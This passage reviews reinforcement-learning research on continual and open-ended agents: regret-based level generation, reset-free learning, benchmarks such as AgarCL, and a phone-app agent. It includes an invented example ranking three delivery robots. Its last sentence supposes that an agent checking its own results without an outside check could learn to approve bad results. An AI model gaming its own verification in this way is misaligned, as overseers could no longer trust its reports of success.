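*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) presents DEGen, a method that tries to improve estimates of regret. It uses a new measure of regret that is better at finding hard levels, and it gives the program that builds the levels more frequent feedback. DEGen consistently outperformed existing methods, by a margin that grew with the size of the environment.

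Researchers still have to test the student on levels the teacher hasn't used. The student's average training score is weak evidence of how well it will do on those levels, because the teacher is designed to choose levels that are hard for the student.

### Learning without resets

Most of these methods let an agent start each episode afresh, but an agent meant to adapt indefinitely can't rely on fresh starts. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) modifies a common learning algorithm to learn from a single stream of experience. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of its average reward and compares each new reward with that estimate. If a robot averages 0.6 per step, a reward of 0.8 is 0.2 better than usual. In the first comparison with the ordinary version, the researchers still reset the robot when it fell over.

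Benchmarks have similar compromises. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), the EARL benchmark lets agents act on their own for long stretches but still resets them occasionally. AgarCL, a current project based on the video game Agar.io, has a continuing world that the agent can only partly see.

Results on AgarCL mainly show that the game is difficult. An agent's overall score doesn't show whether it forgot something, learned unstably or failed to connect a reward with a much earlier action, so AgarCL includes smaller tests that isolate some of these problems.

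In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) want an agent to prepare for unknown tasks by keeping its knowledge easy to rearrange. In the game Minecraft, such an agent would learn building techniques that work anywhere instead of perfecting one fortress in a forest. They measure how many different versions of its knowledge the agent can reliably produce. If it can turn its library of programs into any of eight versions, the library scores 3 bits. A library of useless programs could score just as well, so they first select programs that helped with a task.

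### Three rankings of one robot

Suppose a company compares three delivery robots. The specialist trained in the company's own building and no longer learns. The generalist trained in thousands of buildings and adapts to a new one within minutes by taking notes, but its weights don't change. The learner keeps adjusting its weights and needs 20 days to get used to a new layout.

The company measures deliveries per day in its building as it is now, and success at single deliveries in new buildings. It also measures deliveries per day over 1,000 days in its own building, with a new layout every 100 days. The results might look like this invented example:

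| Robot | Deliveries per day, layout unchanged | Success in new buildings | Deliveries per day over 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 100 | 10% | 37 |
| Generalist | 80 | 90% | 80 |
| Learner | 95 | 40% | 85 |

The generalist ranks last on reward in a fixed environment, first on success on unseen tasks, and second on lifetime performance. The specialist scores 37 on lifetime performance because it makes 100 deliveries a day until the first change and 30 a day afterwards. The learner makes 40 a day for the first 20 days after each change, then returns to 95.

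The lifetime ranking depends on how often the layout changes. If it changed every 20 days, the learner would average only about 41 and the generalist would win. If it never changed, the specialist would win. Choosing the rate of change is therefore much like choosing task weights.

### Choices that every target shares

Much of the work is the same whatever the target. Zhu points out that both policies and world models rely on knowledge of the world. Designers also have to decide what the agent can observe, what it should remember, what it should practise and how to tell whether it has succeeded.

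In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train an agent to use apps on phones in the cloud. Its stated objective is to maximise discounted reward, but the agent's observations include the user's instruction, so the reward can depend on the task. The researchers think the agent also needs a supply of tasks at the edge of its ability, a way to verify results and a lasting memory.

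They can't avoid the problem of resets either. Fully restoring a phone takes several minutes, so after each task they usually just return it to the home screen. Files from earlier tasks may still be there, which could make an instruction to create a file trivial, so they fully restore the phones from time to time. Their system can also require the agent to prepare the phone before a task and tidy up afterwards.

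Beechey and colleagues have so far tested only the part of the system that trains the policy. They eventually want the agent to choose its own tasks and check its own results. This would save people a lot of work, but without an outside check, the agent could learn to approve bad results.
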